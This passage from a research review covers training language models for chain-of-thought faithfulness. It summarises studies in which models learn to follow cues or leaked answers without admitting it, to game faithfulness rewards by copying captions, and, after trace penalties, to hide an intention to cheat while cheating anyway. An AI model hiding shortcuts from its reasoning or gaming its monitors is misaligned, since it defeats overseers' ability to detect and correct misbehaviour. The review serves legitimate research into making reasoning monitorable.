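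This stage used only two cues, a black square and the supposed earlier answer. Turpin and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on seven cues, including five new ones, and based the reward on the model's answer regardless of its reasoning. On 90% of the prompts, they rewarded the wrong answer that the cue indicated. The other 10% had no cue, and they rewarded the correct answer.

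They compared three starting points: the original model, a model with verbalization fine-tuning, and a model with consistency training. Their main measure is the share of all responses in which the model follows the cue and doesn't admit it:

undetected share = (1 − admission rate) × cue influence rate

| Before reinforcement learning | Cue influence afterwards | Admission rate afterwards | Undetected share |
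|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | Over 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | Over 99% | 94% | 6% |

*Averages over the five cues that the fine-tuning did not use*

All three models learned to give the wrong answer almost every time a cue pointed to it. Verbalization fine-tuning itself slightly increased the influence of cues. The fine-tuning gives developers a better chance of noticing the flaw in the reward, but it doesn't protect people who only use the answers.

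Fine-tuning raised the admission rate on the new cues from 8% to 43%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 94% without rewarding admissions. Turpin and colleagues had expected the starting point to matter, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already tries. A trace that names the cue and follows it leads reliably to the rewarded answer, so reinforcement learning can strengthen such traces if the model sometimes writes them. The original model rarely did, and reinforcement learning mostly strengthened its responses that didn't mention the cue.

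Consistency training did worst, which fits Imran and colleagues' finding that it makes models less likely to mention cues that still affect them. Reinforcement learning made models rely on the cues again, but they did not go back to mentioning them.

The 6% figure is weaker evidence than G-mean that a model isn't reporting cue use by habit, because a model whose every response reported following a cue would have an undetected share of zero. Once a model follows nearly every cue, nearly every such report is true, so the admission rate can't distinguish honest reports from habitual ones. Turpin and colleagues therefore examined excessive admissions separately. When Hase and Potts compared their method with verbalization fine-tuning, using gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, theirs had higher recall and fewer false positives on both trained and unseen cues. That comparison concerns disclosure after fine-tuning,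 while verbalization fine-tuning is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably train models to disclose the shortcuts they use. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares it with automatic prompt optimisation, which improves a model's score by rewriting its instructions without changing its parameters. Models that had learned to exploit flawed rewards through reinforcement learning disclosed this inconsistently, and usually only in passing. Optimised prompts that led to frequent exploitation often described the trick in detail. A developer can find such a trick by reading one prompt instead of checking the reasoning in every response.

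### Showing the judge what the cue did

The reward in the experiment by Turpin and colleagues did not depend on the reasoning, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it used a shortcut. Preference training often uses a reward model that scores the whole response, which can penalise an admission but cannot detect a shortcut that the reasoning leaves out.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) describes two tasks in which a model can take a forbidden shortcut. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B solves algebra problems with a prompt that includes a "math book" containing the solutions and an instruction not to use them. In the second, called BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun and must not rely on stereotypes about a profession.

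Llama used the forbidden information even before preference training. Its accuracy on the algebra problems was 18.1 percentage points higher with the solution in the prompt, but its responses acknowledged using the book only 1.6 points more often. Using a reward model to select the highest-scoring of 16 responses to each problem made this worse, raising accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% while lowering the acknowledgment rate from 2.7% to 1.7%.

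The remedy is to test whether the cue influenced the answer and give the reward model the result. Ferreira and colleagues have the model answer again with an unrelated solution in the book, or with "person" in place of the profession. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the copy of the response given to the reward model, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." They call this information a causal attribution. They then rank ten responses to each prompt and train the model to prefer the highest-ranked to the lowest-ranked.

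One version adds the sentence whenever the model's answers with and without the cue differ. A stricter version adds it only if the model gives the answer the cue favours when the cue is present and a different answer when it is absent. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gives the favoured answer only when the cue is present and the explanation doesn't disclose that the model used the cue.

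| Preference training | Math book, 8B judge | Math book, 27B judge | BiasQA, 8B judge | BiasQA, 27B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward | 25.7% | 27.2% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Sentence added if the answers differ | 24.5% | 28.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Sentence added if the cue was followed | 22.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 12.3% |

*Unfaithful explanations among Llama-3.1-8B's most probable responses. The judges are reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters.*

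The added sentence clearly helped on BiasQA but made little difference on the math book. The best result on the math book, 22.8%, is only 2 points below the model without preference training, or about five of the 254 test problems. One possible reason is that when the model can't solve a problem honestly, copying the solution can still earn a higher reward, even with the added sentence. The reward model, a 27-billion-parameter judge, scored correct answers that admitted using the book below correct answers that didn't, but above wrong answers.

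This method is also less focused on disclosure than the other two. The reward model receives the added sentence whether or not the trace already contains an admission, so training penalizes using the cue as well as hiding it. Unfaithful explanations can therefore fall because the model uses the cue less or because it admits using it more. On BiasQA, preference training with the added sentence brought the rate of stereotyped answers 7 to 8 points closer to the rate without the profession than ordinary preference training did, so part of the improvement came from relying less on the cue. The rate of admissions typically rose too.

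Ferreira and colleagues also suggest using the causal attribution as a filter, by discarding responses that fail the test. To find and remove cues automatically, they propose having one language model look for protected information in each prompt and another rewrite the prompt without it. This method would still depend on a list of what to look for.

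## What happens when a faithfulness score becomes the training target?

Most of the methods described so far score a set of examples and then train on them. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new traces as it trains, and the score determines which become more likely. Training therefore reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the reasoning more faithful.

### The advantage as an example weight

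Suppose the model has written several responses yᵢ to a prompt x. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning then updates the parameters by

θ ← θ + η Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log p_θ(yᵢ | x)

An example's loss is −log p, so this is weighted fine-tuning with the advantage Aᵢ as the example weight. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the advantage is a response's reward minus the average reward of all responses to the same prompt. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and two of eight responses are correct, those two get a weight of 0.75 and the others get −0.25. Standard GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

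When all eight responses earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. But suppose all eight are correct and four earn a bonus of 0.3 for faithful reasoning. Dividing by the standard deviation gives those four a weight of +1 and the others −1, the same as if four had been right and four wrong. A small bonus can therefore determine everything the model learns from an easy prompt.

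### A reward for needing the reasoning

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested a faithfulness reward on a task with two possible outputs. Qwen3-8B reads the start of a synthetic group conversation and must either speak or stay silent. It should speak if, for example, the group has accepted a wrong deadline. About 13% of the dataset's 173,000 decision points call for speaking. The model can decide directly or write a chain of thought first.

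The reward was

r = 1[correct] · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

where dep is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision after shortened reasoning, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision earns 1 or 1.3, and a wrong one earns nothing.

| Training | Reasons first | Macro-F1 | Opportunities missed | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.096 | 3% | 99% |
| None | yes | 0.536 | 58% | 23% |
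| Fine-tuned on decisions only | no | 0.620 | 8% | 28% |
| Fine-tuned on decisions only | yes | 0.367 | 24% | 62% |
| Reward for correct decisions | yes | 0.520 | 40% | 33% |
| Reward with the bonus | yes | 0.549 | 47% | 25% |

*Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for speaking and for staying silent.*

The bonus made no meaningful difference. The published rates imply that the test set had 38 moments that called for speaking and 362 that didn't. The model trained with the bonus caught four more opportunities than the untrained model and made eight more needless interventions. A model that never spoke would have a macro-F1 of 0.475. Mendi and Bent treat macro-F1 scores of 0.520, 0.536 and 0.549 as indistinguishable because training runs with different random seeds vary by more than the gaps between these scores. They report this variation only for a measure of dependence on reasoning,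 not for macro-F1, but the small counts support the same conclusion.

The model that wrote no reasoning made the best decisions, but it left an overseer nothing to read. Making that model reason first lowered its score to 0.367, below the untrained model's.

### What the bonus paid for

Mendi and Bent trained two versions with the bonus. The one that scored 0.549 compared the full reasoning with empty reasoning. Without reasoning, the untrained model speaks almost every time, so at the start of training nearly every correct silence would receive a reward of 1.3 and nearly every correct intervention a reward of 1. Every response to a given prompt has the same correct decision, so nearly all the correct ones would receive the same reward. The bonus would therefore hardly separate good reasoning from bad, and if the training used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the bonus would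 have almost no effect on the weights.

The other version cut the reasoning off partway. It scored 0.500, and Mendi and Bent used it for all their tests of whether the reasoning mattered. With this version, the bonus can differ between correct responses, but it may still reward the wrong thing. In the untrained model, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changed decisions switched to speaking, the model's default when it doesn't reason. Mendi and Bent conclude that disrupting the usual format pushes the model back to this default, and that a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a reasoning span without relying more on its content.

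The filler test isn't decisive, because it replaces all the content, while the cut removes only half. Some of the 27.7% may come from losing useful reasoning in the second half. Keeping the first half and replacing only the second half with filler would separate the two explanations.

The difference between the two rates, 12.6 points, does show that the content of the first half has some influence. Mendi and Bent call this difference the dependence gap. Training with the bonus didn't increase it:

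| Training | Dependence gap in each run (percentage points) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Reward for correct decisions | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Reward with the bonus | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 | 8.4 |

The bonus may have prevented part of a decline, but the difference between the two averages is only about one standard error. With one run per condition, the bonus could have appeared to raise dependence by 15 points or lower it by 5, depending on the seeds.

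Mendi and Bent also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the coming decision from the model's internal activations. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random speaking case above a random silent one, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the untrained model reasoned, a probe scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 of a classifier using only the conversation's text. The score stayed near that level through three-quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.98 at the end. In the model fine-tuned to decide directly, a probe scored 0.997 before any reasoning. So the untrained model doesn't seem to decide first and then justify the decision, although the probe found a modest early signal on full conversations. Neither reward changed this pattern.

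The reason stated in the trace matched the dataset's label for the conversation 37.8% of the time before training and 47.4% after training with the bonus. This increase doesn't show that the traces became more faithful, because the match rate measures whether the stated reason is the right one, not whether the model used it. The labels are also hard to apply, since two people who classified the same 120 traces agreed on only 38.3% of them.

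### Prompts with nothing to learn from

Another explanation for the null result is that the model received little training signal. In the original runs, all eight responses earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups. The model always answered correctly in many of these groups, but in others it was confidently wrong. The bonus can't help when the model is confidently wrong, because it multiplies a reward of zero.

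Mendi and Bent tested this explanation by sampling 16 responses per prompt, with more variety among them, and training for longer. Only about 3 in 16 groups of responses then had identical rewards, and they estimate that the usable signal grew five to ten times. The score still levelled off at about the same value as before. They tracked it on just 60 examples, so they could have missed a modest gain, but a shortage of signal is probably not the whole explanation.

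When reinforcement learning deducted 0.5 points for each missed opportunity to speak, the model missed only 16% of them but spoke needlessly 79% of the time. This training made the model more likely to speak but no better at judging when it should.

Supervised fine-tuning had a similar limit. Mendi and Bent took traces in which the untrained model had made the right decision, and applied the loss only to the decision. They excluded wrong decisions because a trace written to fit a known answer would be a rationalisation, but this left no examples of the mistakes the model needed to correct. The remaining examples also provided little training signal, because the model gives its decision a probability near 1 by the end of its reasoning, so the loss is close to zero.

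This training lowered macro-F1 from the untrained model's 0.536 to between 0.357 and 0.455, depending on the share of examples that called for speaking. Mendi and Bent attribute the decline to training sets with too many such examples. That fits the lowest scores, but macro-F1 still fell to 0.455 when the share was 13%, the same as in the real data.

### Scrambling the steps

Rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning can also do harm. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on 500 problems of five other kinds. The untrained model solved 37.0%, and a reward for correct answers alone raised this to 41.8%. Adding either of two rewards based on cutting the reasoning short lowered it to 34.2%, about 2.5 standard errors below the result for correctness alone if the results are independent. A model can make shortened reasoning less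 useful by leaving information until the end, and Yu and colleagues found that existing rewards of this kind led to less informative traces, with less exploration and self-correction. Basu and Chakraborty reward a model when dropping a step changes its answer, so their method could encourage the same behaviour.

The alternative that Yu and colleagues propose keeps every step but shuffles the order:

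F = ℓ(original trace) − average of ℓ(shuffled traces)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer, given the question and the trace. If ℓ is −0.1 with the trace in its original order and averages −0.9 after shuffling, F is 0.8. The method ranks the correct responses to each question by F, then gives the higher-ranked ones a bonus and the lower-ranked ones a penalty.

This reward reached 46.8% on the unfamiliar puzzles and beat the others at every difficulty level. At the default level, its lead over the reward for correctness alone was about 1.6 standard errors. When hints changed the models' answers, the models acknowledged them 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative. The reward didn't involve hints, so this is better evidence of faithfulness than a rise in F would be.

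A frozen copy of the starting model computes F, so F doesn't measure whether the model in training relies on its reasoning. F can also be higher for cluttered traces. If a trace includes attempts of 20 and 22 before the final answer of 24, only the order shows which number is final, so shuffling would disrupt it more than it would disrupt a trace that went straight to 24.

### Can other models follow the reasoning?

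*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMUL, a training method in which the reward comes from other models. REMUL cuts a reasoning trace off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three "listener" models, one of them a copy of the starting model, each continue from every cut to an answer. The model being trained earns a point for each of the nine answers that matches its own, whether or not its own is correct. A separate round of fine-tuning then trains it on correct answers, with the reasoning excluded from the loss.

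Sivakumaran and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter models on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested them on four other benchmarks. They compared REMUL with alternatives, including a model they rewarded directly for mentioning hints.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | Hint mentioned | Cutting score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
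| Reward for mentioning hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |

*Averages over four benchmarks. "Hint mentioned" covers cases where a hint changed the answer. The last two scores are higher when cutting the reasoning or adding mistakes to it does more damage.*

The model trained to mention hints improved greatly at mentioning them but scored below the untrained model on the other two measures of faithfulness. It would have seemed the most faithful of the five models to anyone who checked only the measure it was trained on. The model trained with the listener reward improved on all three measures, although none of them was a training target.

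An obvious way to game the listener reward is to state the answer in the first quarter of the trace, which would make every listener agree with the model. Cutting the later reasoning would then hardly matter, so the cutting score would fall. That score rose on three of the four benchmarks, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to do this.

The gains are still small. On the hardest benchmark, hint mentions went from 34 of 60 cases to 35 of 59. On the largest, with over 1,200 cases, the gain was 2.8 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. The rate rose on every benchmark for both models, which is more convincing than any single result, but Sivakumaran and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. Their program also counts a hint as mentioned if it finds phrases such as "I agree". After training, the model changed its answer to match hints slightly more often (41.8%,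 compared with 38.6% before).

Adding the listener reward to the reward for correct answers left Qwen3-14B below the untrained model on both average accuracy and hint mentions, so REMUL trains for accuracy in a separate stage. That stage may undo some of the gain in faithfulness, since all three faithfulness measures are lower for REMUL than for the listener reward alone. If the stage includes traces that led to wrong answers, it trains the model to give the right answer after reasoning that doesn't support it.

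### Rewarding each sentence

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, reward each sentence of a trace separately. Their method, FaithRL, is for questions about a given passage. They call a sentence faithful if the passage supports it, which is closer to soundness than to faithfulness.

If the final answer is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1. If it is right, a checking model gives each supported sentence +1 and each unsupported one −1. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the method also cuts the trace there and has the model write a new ending. The two versions share an opening, so the difference in reward falls on their endings. If the old version earns −1 and the new one +1, the shared opening gets the average, 0, and each ending keeps its own version's reward.

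The sentence rewards let the model earn reward by writing supported sentences that added no new information, so Nie and colleagues reduced the reward for sentences that closely repeated earlier ones.

For a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of answers supported by the passage rose from 66.2% to 79.8%, averaged over five runs. In traces with correct answers on one dataset of news questions, unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. A model other than the one that supplied the rewards judged these sentences, so the drop doesn't just reflect higher scores from the reward model.

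Most of the gain in supported answers seems to come from the rewritten endings. Without them, the share of supported answers was 67.2%, only a percentage point above the untrained model's. The comparison with ordinary GRPO is less informative, because rewarding correct answers lowered this model's accuracy from 44.9% to 38.7%, which suggests the baseline was poorly tuned.

### When consistency is easy to fake

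Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied a model that answers questions about images. They use "faithfulness" to mean consistency between the reasoning and the answer. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose during training but consistency generally fell. They then rewarded an answer only if it was correct and a judge model found that the reasoning supported it, which kept accuracy and consistency from diverging.

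The training was also meant to teach the model to resist misleading text. Forty percent of the training examples included an added caption or the opening of a chain of thought, half of them right and half wrong. This made the model much better at ignoring wrong captions when the consistency reward was left out, but when it was included, training became unstable and sometimes collapsed.

In one test, a caption wrongly said that celery sticks lay between the hummus and the chocolates. The model trained without the consistency reward described the picture itself and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with the reward copied the caption into its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The reward didn't measure whether the model had used the picture. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it encouraged copying, because copying a correct caption gives a correct answer with perfectly consistent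 reasoning, while describing the image risks a mismatch.

### How a score can fall without worse explanations

Faithfulness scores also move when nobody trains on them. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models to reason more briefly, using three kinds of length pressure. They then measured how much a trace helped other models predict the trained model's answer to a related question, such as one about a patient with a higher genetic risk. With a as the predictors' accuracy, the score is

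(a with trace − a without trace) / (1 − a without trace)

For the untrained Olmo3-7B, the trace raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%. The gain is 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, which gives a score of 38%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training. The change in score was strongly related to the change in how stable the model's answers were (a correlation of 0.87), measured as the share of ten repeated answers that matched the most common one. It was only weakly related to the change in trace length (0.46), so the drop probably isn't mainly due to shorter traces leaving out important reasons. If a model gives its usual answer to a question only 80% of the time, a predictor can't be right more often than that, whatever explanation it sees. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimate that this lower ceiling accounts for more than half of the loss in 8 of the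 11 cases.

Before training, when Olmo predicted whether patients had diabetes, it answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After one kind of training, it answered yes for 91% of the diabetic group, about half of the prediabetic group and a quarter of those with normal levels. It still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose levels reliably, and its faithfulness score fell from 77% to 12%.

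The traces got worse in one respect. When the related question had a different answer from the original, the traces misled the predictors more than before in 10 of the 15 combinations.

Unstable answers lower the prediction score, but they can raise a score like LIFT's, which counts a changed answer as evidence that a step mattered. The same change in a model could therefore look like a loss of faithfulness in one study and a gain in another. A rise in the prediction score is also ambiguous. On a set of bank marketing questions, one model's score rose by around 20 points as its answers became more stable.

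A monitor could still detect that a user's views had changed the answer even when reasoning traces were up to 70% shorter. Misleading remarks in medical questions became much harder to detect only under the tightest length limit. Some shortened traces stopped mentioning the remark, while others presented it as confirming a medical argument.

### Training pressure on what the reasoning says

Rewarding or penalising what a model writes, rather than how much, can teach it to hide things. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised traces that revealed an intention to cheat. The models learned to conceal the intention and went on cheating. Baker and colleagues suggested that developers who want to keep using the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour may have to avoid putting strong training pressure on it, even if the models perform somewhat worse.

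This concern applies less directly to rewards for disclosure, which push the model to reveal more. But any reward based on the trace encourages the model to write what the judge scores highly. In Sivakumaran and colleagues' experiments, the hint-trained model learned to mention hints while its answers came to depend less on its reasoning. Counterfactual Simulation Training limits this risk by also penalising false admissions.

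### Controls for a faithfulness reward

A test that removes reasoning needs a comparison that removes the content but keeps the format. Mendi and Bent suggest building this comparison into the reward. One way would be to reward a response when filler changes the decision but the first half of the real reasoning doesn't. On average, that would reward the dependence gap instead of the raw effect of cutting. A model might still exploit this reward by stating its decision early, so the reward would also need to check when the decision appears.

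Comparisons also need several training runs, because testing one trained model on more examples doesn't show how another run would turn out. With the variation that Mendi and Bent observed, detecting a 5-point difference in the dependence gap at two standard errors would take roughly 14 runs of each reward. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that changing the random seed sometimes mattered more than changing the training data.

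The final evaluation should include a measure not used in training, preferably one that fails in a different way. Zhao and colleagues used one Qwen3 model to reward consistency and another to evaluate it. Two other judges mostly agreed with the evaluator, but this was tested on models that had never been trained against a Qwen3 judge. A new judge would catch a model that had learned what one judge scores highly, but not one that had learned to copy captions. Wrong captions exposed the copying because models that copied them gave the wrong answer.

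## Does the training change how the model computes its answers, or only what it writes?

If the model that copied 48 from a problem ID gets a higher faithfulness score after training, it may still be copying its answer from the ID, either without mentioning the ID in its trace or now mentioning it. Or it may now compute its answer through the steps it writes.

| Test | Shortcut decides, unreported | Shortcut decides, reported | Answer computed through the reasoning |
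|---|---|---|---|
| Add an unfamiliar shortcut | The model follows it and doesn't mention it | The model follows it, and mentions it if the training generalised | The model mostly ignores it |
| Make the model answer without reasoning | The shortcut has as much effect as with reasoning | The shortcut has as much effect as with reasoning | The shortcut may have more effect, and accuracy falls on hard problems |
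| Replace the activations for the ID before the model reasons | The answer changes | The admission and the answer change | Little changes |
| Replace the activations for a reasoning step | Little changes | The answer changes if the model reads it from its admission | The answer changes |
| Retrain briefly on the old data | There is nothing to restore | The admissions soon disappear | Copying returns quickly only if that route survived the training |

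A model that reports the leak may really take its answer from the sentence that reports it. Intervening on the steps can't distinguish this from sound reasoning, so a test also has to intervene on the ID before the model starts to write.

Answers given without reasoning should also be compared with answers given with it, because a model that has learned to use its steps may fall back on the ID when it can't write any. Suppose a wrong ID changes 30% of the model's answers without reasoning. If it also changes 30% of the answers with reasoning, the steps aren't replacing the shortcut, but if it changes only 3% of them, the steps are replacing it.

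Retraining shows whether the model still has its old way of computing answers, but not whether it was using it. Retraining also needs a baseline, because any model can learn to copy a leaked answer. For example, Turpin and colleagues' three models all learned to follow cues under reinforcement learning, whatever their earlier training.

Counterfactual Simulation Training seems to teach the model to report a shortcut it still uses. Hase and Potts found that cues changed about as many answers after training as before, and that disclosure of cues transferred poorly to cues arguing against an answer. But these tests used only the model's text and answers, and other tools can examine its internal computation.

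### Probes and what they can't prove

If a probe can read a fact, such as the number in the ID, from a model's activations on new examples, then the activations contain that fact. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes probes as testing whether information is present, regardless of whether the model uses it.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to look for motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts a hinted answer and then writes a justification for it. They gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They called a response motivated if the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, and aligned if the model would have chosen that option anyway. For two of the three kinds of hint, they dropped traces containing words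 such as "hint" or "expert", so the probes had to work on traces that didn't mention the hint.

The probes could predict which responses would be motivated before the model had written any reasoning. They ranked a random motivated case above a random non-motivated one 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These early probes separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole trace. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and a smaller one for Llama-3.1-8B.

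The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same hint and dataset, while GPT-5-nano was given only a description of the hint. The early result also doesn't prove that the model's answer was already fixed. A hint is more likely to change the model's answer when the model is uncertain, so a probe that detected only uncertainty would still beat guessing. Predicting the switches from the model's confidence without the hint would test this explanation.

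Another experiment shows that a model can represent a hint without following it. At the end of the reasoning, a probe identified the hinted option with more than 86% accuracy in Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had resisted the hint. In one setting with Qwen, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, but they leave open whether the features their probes detect cause motivated reasoning. The pattern may depend on the task, since Mendi and Bent's probes detected little sign of the decision to speak until late in the trace.

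When such probes are run before and after training, the score can change because the questions have changed. If training makes a model follow fewer hints, the cases where it still follows them may be unusual. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, had this problem with a small model that learned to follow chains of relations. The probe was meant for questions the model couldn't yet answer, so questions left the sample as the model learned to answer them. No fixed set of questions was large enough to follow over time, so Lam-Muir didn't report a trend. A study of faithfulness training could keep only the questions where the hint changes the answer both before and after training, if enough of them remain.

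### Patching a stated step

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information. The method, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes it, needs two versions of a prompt. Researchers save the activations from one version, run the model on the other, and insert some of the saved activations partway through. They then measure how much of the first version's behaviour returns:

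recovered share = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt)

Here ℓ is the model's raw score for the answer to the clean prompt. If that score is 8 on the clean prompt, 2 on the altered one and 6.5 after patching, the recovered share is 4.5/6 = 75%. (The patching literature often calls this ratio "faithfulness", which has nothing to do with whether a trace is honest.)

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied patching to the steps a model writes. They gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented names and had it follow a chain of two to six relations, naming the result of each step. For each step, they changed one fact in the prompt so that the step would produce a different name. They saved the activations at that name and inserted them where the model had written the original one. They counted the step as used in computing the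 final answer only if that answer switched to the one implied by the new name. This test is stricter than checking for any change in the answer, which could happen just because the patch damaged the computation.

The answer switched as predicted in 76.9% of 851 cases, compared with 11.3% when the patch went to a random place. Patching the fact in the prompt, which served as an upper limit, worked in 83% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tested the same questions by editing the text. They changed the name in the written step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue, which switched the answer in 88.2% of cases.

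On matched cases, the text edit switched the answer more often than the patch did, by 11.4 percentage points. In 111 cases only the text edit switched the answer, and in 14 only the patch did. The gap was largest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 points for those with two relations, compared with 6.6 points for those with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text tests overstate how often the answer depends on the reasoning steps, especially where the reasoning looks most fluent.

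The gap could also mean that patching understates the true share. The main patch changes activations from the eighth of 36 layers onwards, so the original name can still reach later words through the layers below. A patch could therefore fail even on a step that the model uses. Patching the fact in the prompt failed in 17% of cases, which also suggests that some failures come from the method. The true share may lie between the two results.

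Both scores also include steps that only state the answer. The 224 usable responses contain at most 724 steps before the last one, so at least 127 of the 851 patches changed a final step. Changing a final step tests whether the model copies its last line, which is easier than continuing from an intermediate result. Reporting the final steps separately would show how much they raised the average.

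The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its reasoning steps. Its patching score was 54.8% overall, falling from 68.4% with two relations to 29.7% with six. The larger model's score stayed between 75% and 79% for every number of relations. These results only weakly suggest that stronger models use their steps more, because they come from two models and one artificial task.

Nobody trained these models for faithfulness, but the paired tests would suit a method such as LIFT, whose training score comes from a text edit. If both test scores rose after training, the model's answers would probably depend more on its reasoning steps. If only the text score rose, the model might just have learned to react to altered text.

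### Unlearning a reasoning step

Editing a step removes it from the text, but the model may still know the fact that the step stated. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to erase the fact from the parameters:

1. Have the model reason through a multiple-choice question, and split the trace into sentences.
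2. Train a copy of the model to make the content words of one sentence less probable, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other text.
3. Have the copy answer the question directly, without reasoning.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each sentence. The trace counts as faithful if erasing any one sentence changes the answer.

Across four models and four datasets, the answer changed in 22% to 71% of cases. In 12 of the 16 model and dataset combinations, this rate was higher than in a test that adds a mistake to the text. When the answer changed, the copy's new reasoning usually also supported a different answer (67% to 94% of the cases judged), so the erasure affected more than which letter the copy chose. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 0.3 points.

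Tutek and colleagues call their score a lower bound on faithfulness. An answer can stay the same after an erasure because the erasure failed or because the model had another way to reach it, and neither would mean the trace is unfaithful. But the score can also be too high, because each erasure changed between 0.5% and 5.2% of the answers to other questions in the same dataset. If these side effects were independent, erasing five sentences would change 2% to 23% of answers by accident. Erasing five unrelated sentences for each question would give a better baseline.

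The method also has a narrower scope than patching. It tests whether facts stated in the trace also support the direct answer, and it includes only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. This excludes problems that the model can solve only by writing out steps. Unlearning also couldn't reveal a leak through a problem ID, because the number in the ID comes from the prompt and the model doesn't store it in its parameters.

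### The same model before and after training

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same model at several stages of training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on two- to six-digit addition problems after three successive stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Addition makes the results easier to interpret because the intermediate values, such as the carry from one column to the next, are always known.

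Dalton found no simple new internal variable after reinforcement learning. At the end of the prompt, probes predicted whether a column would receive a carry with 71.1% accuracy in the first checkpoint and 73.8% in the last, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common case. Two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, accuracy was 57.2% and 60.8%, so the probes detected little carry information to compare between checkpoints.

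The usefulness of the written reasoning had changed. Dalton gave each checkpoint complete traces, written by itself or by the other checkpoint, on 100 problems with two or four digits.

| Model that answers | Trace from the first checkpoint | Trace from the last checkpoint | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| Last checkpoint | 91% | 95% | 98% |

*Share of correct answers*

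The first and last checkpoints both did better with the last checkpoint's traces, and neither was clearly better at using a given trace. But on these easy problems both did best with no trace at all, so the later traces were mainly less harmful. The traces still influenced the answers. In 10 cases, the first checkpoint's trace ended in a wrong answer on a problem that both checkpoints would have got right without it. After reading the trace, the first checkpoint gave the wrong answer on all 10 and the last on 7. On a wider set that included six-digit problems, reasoning raised the last checkpoint's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%.

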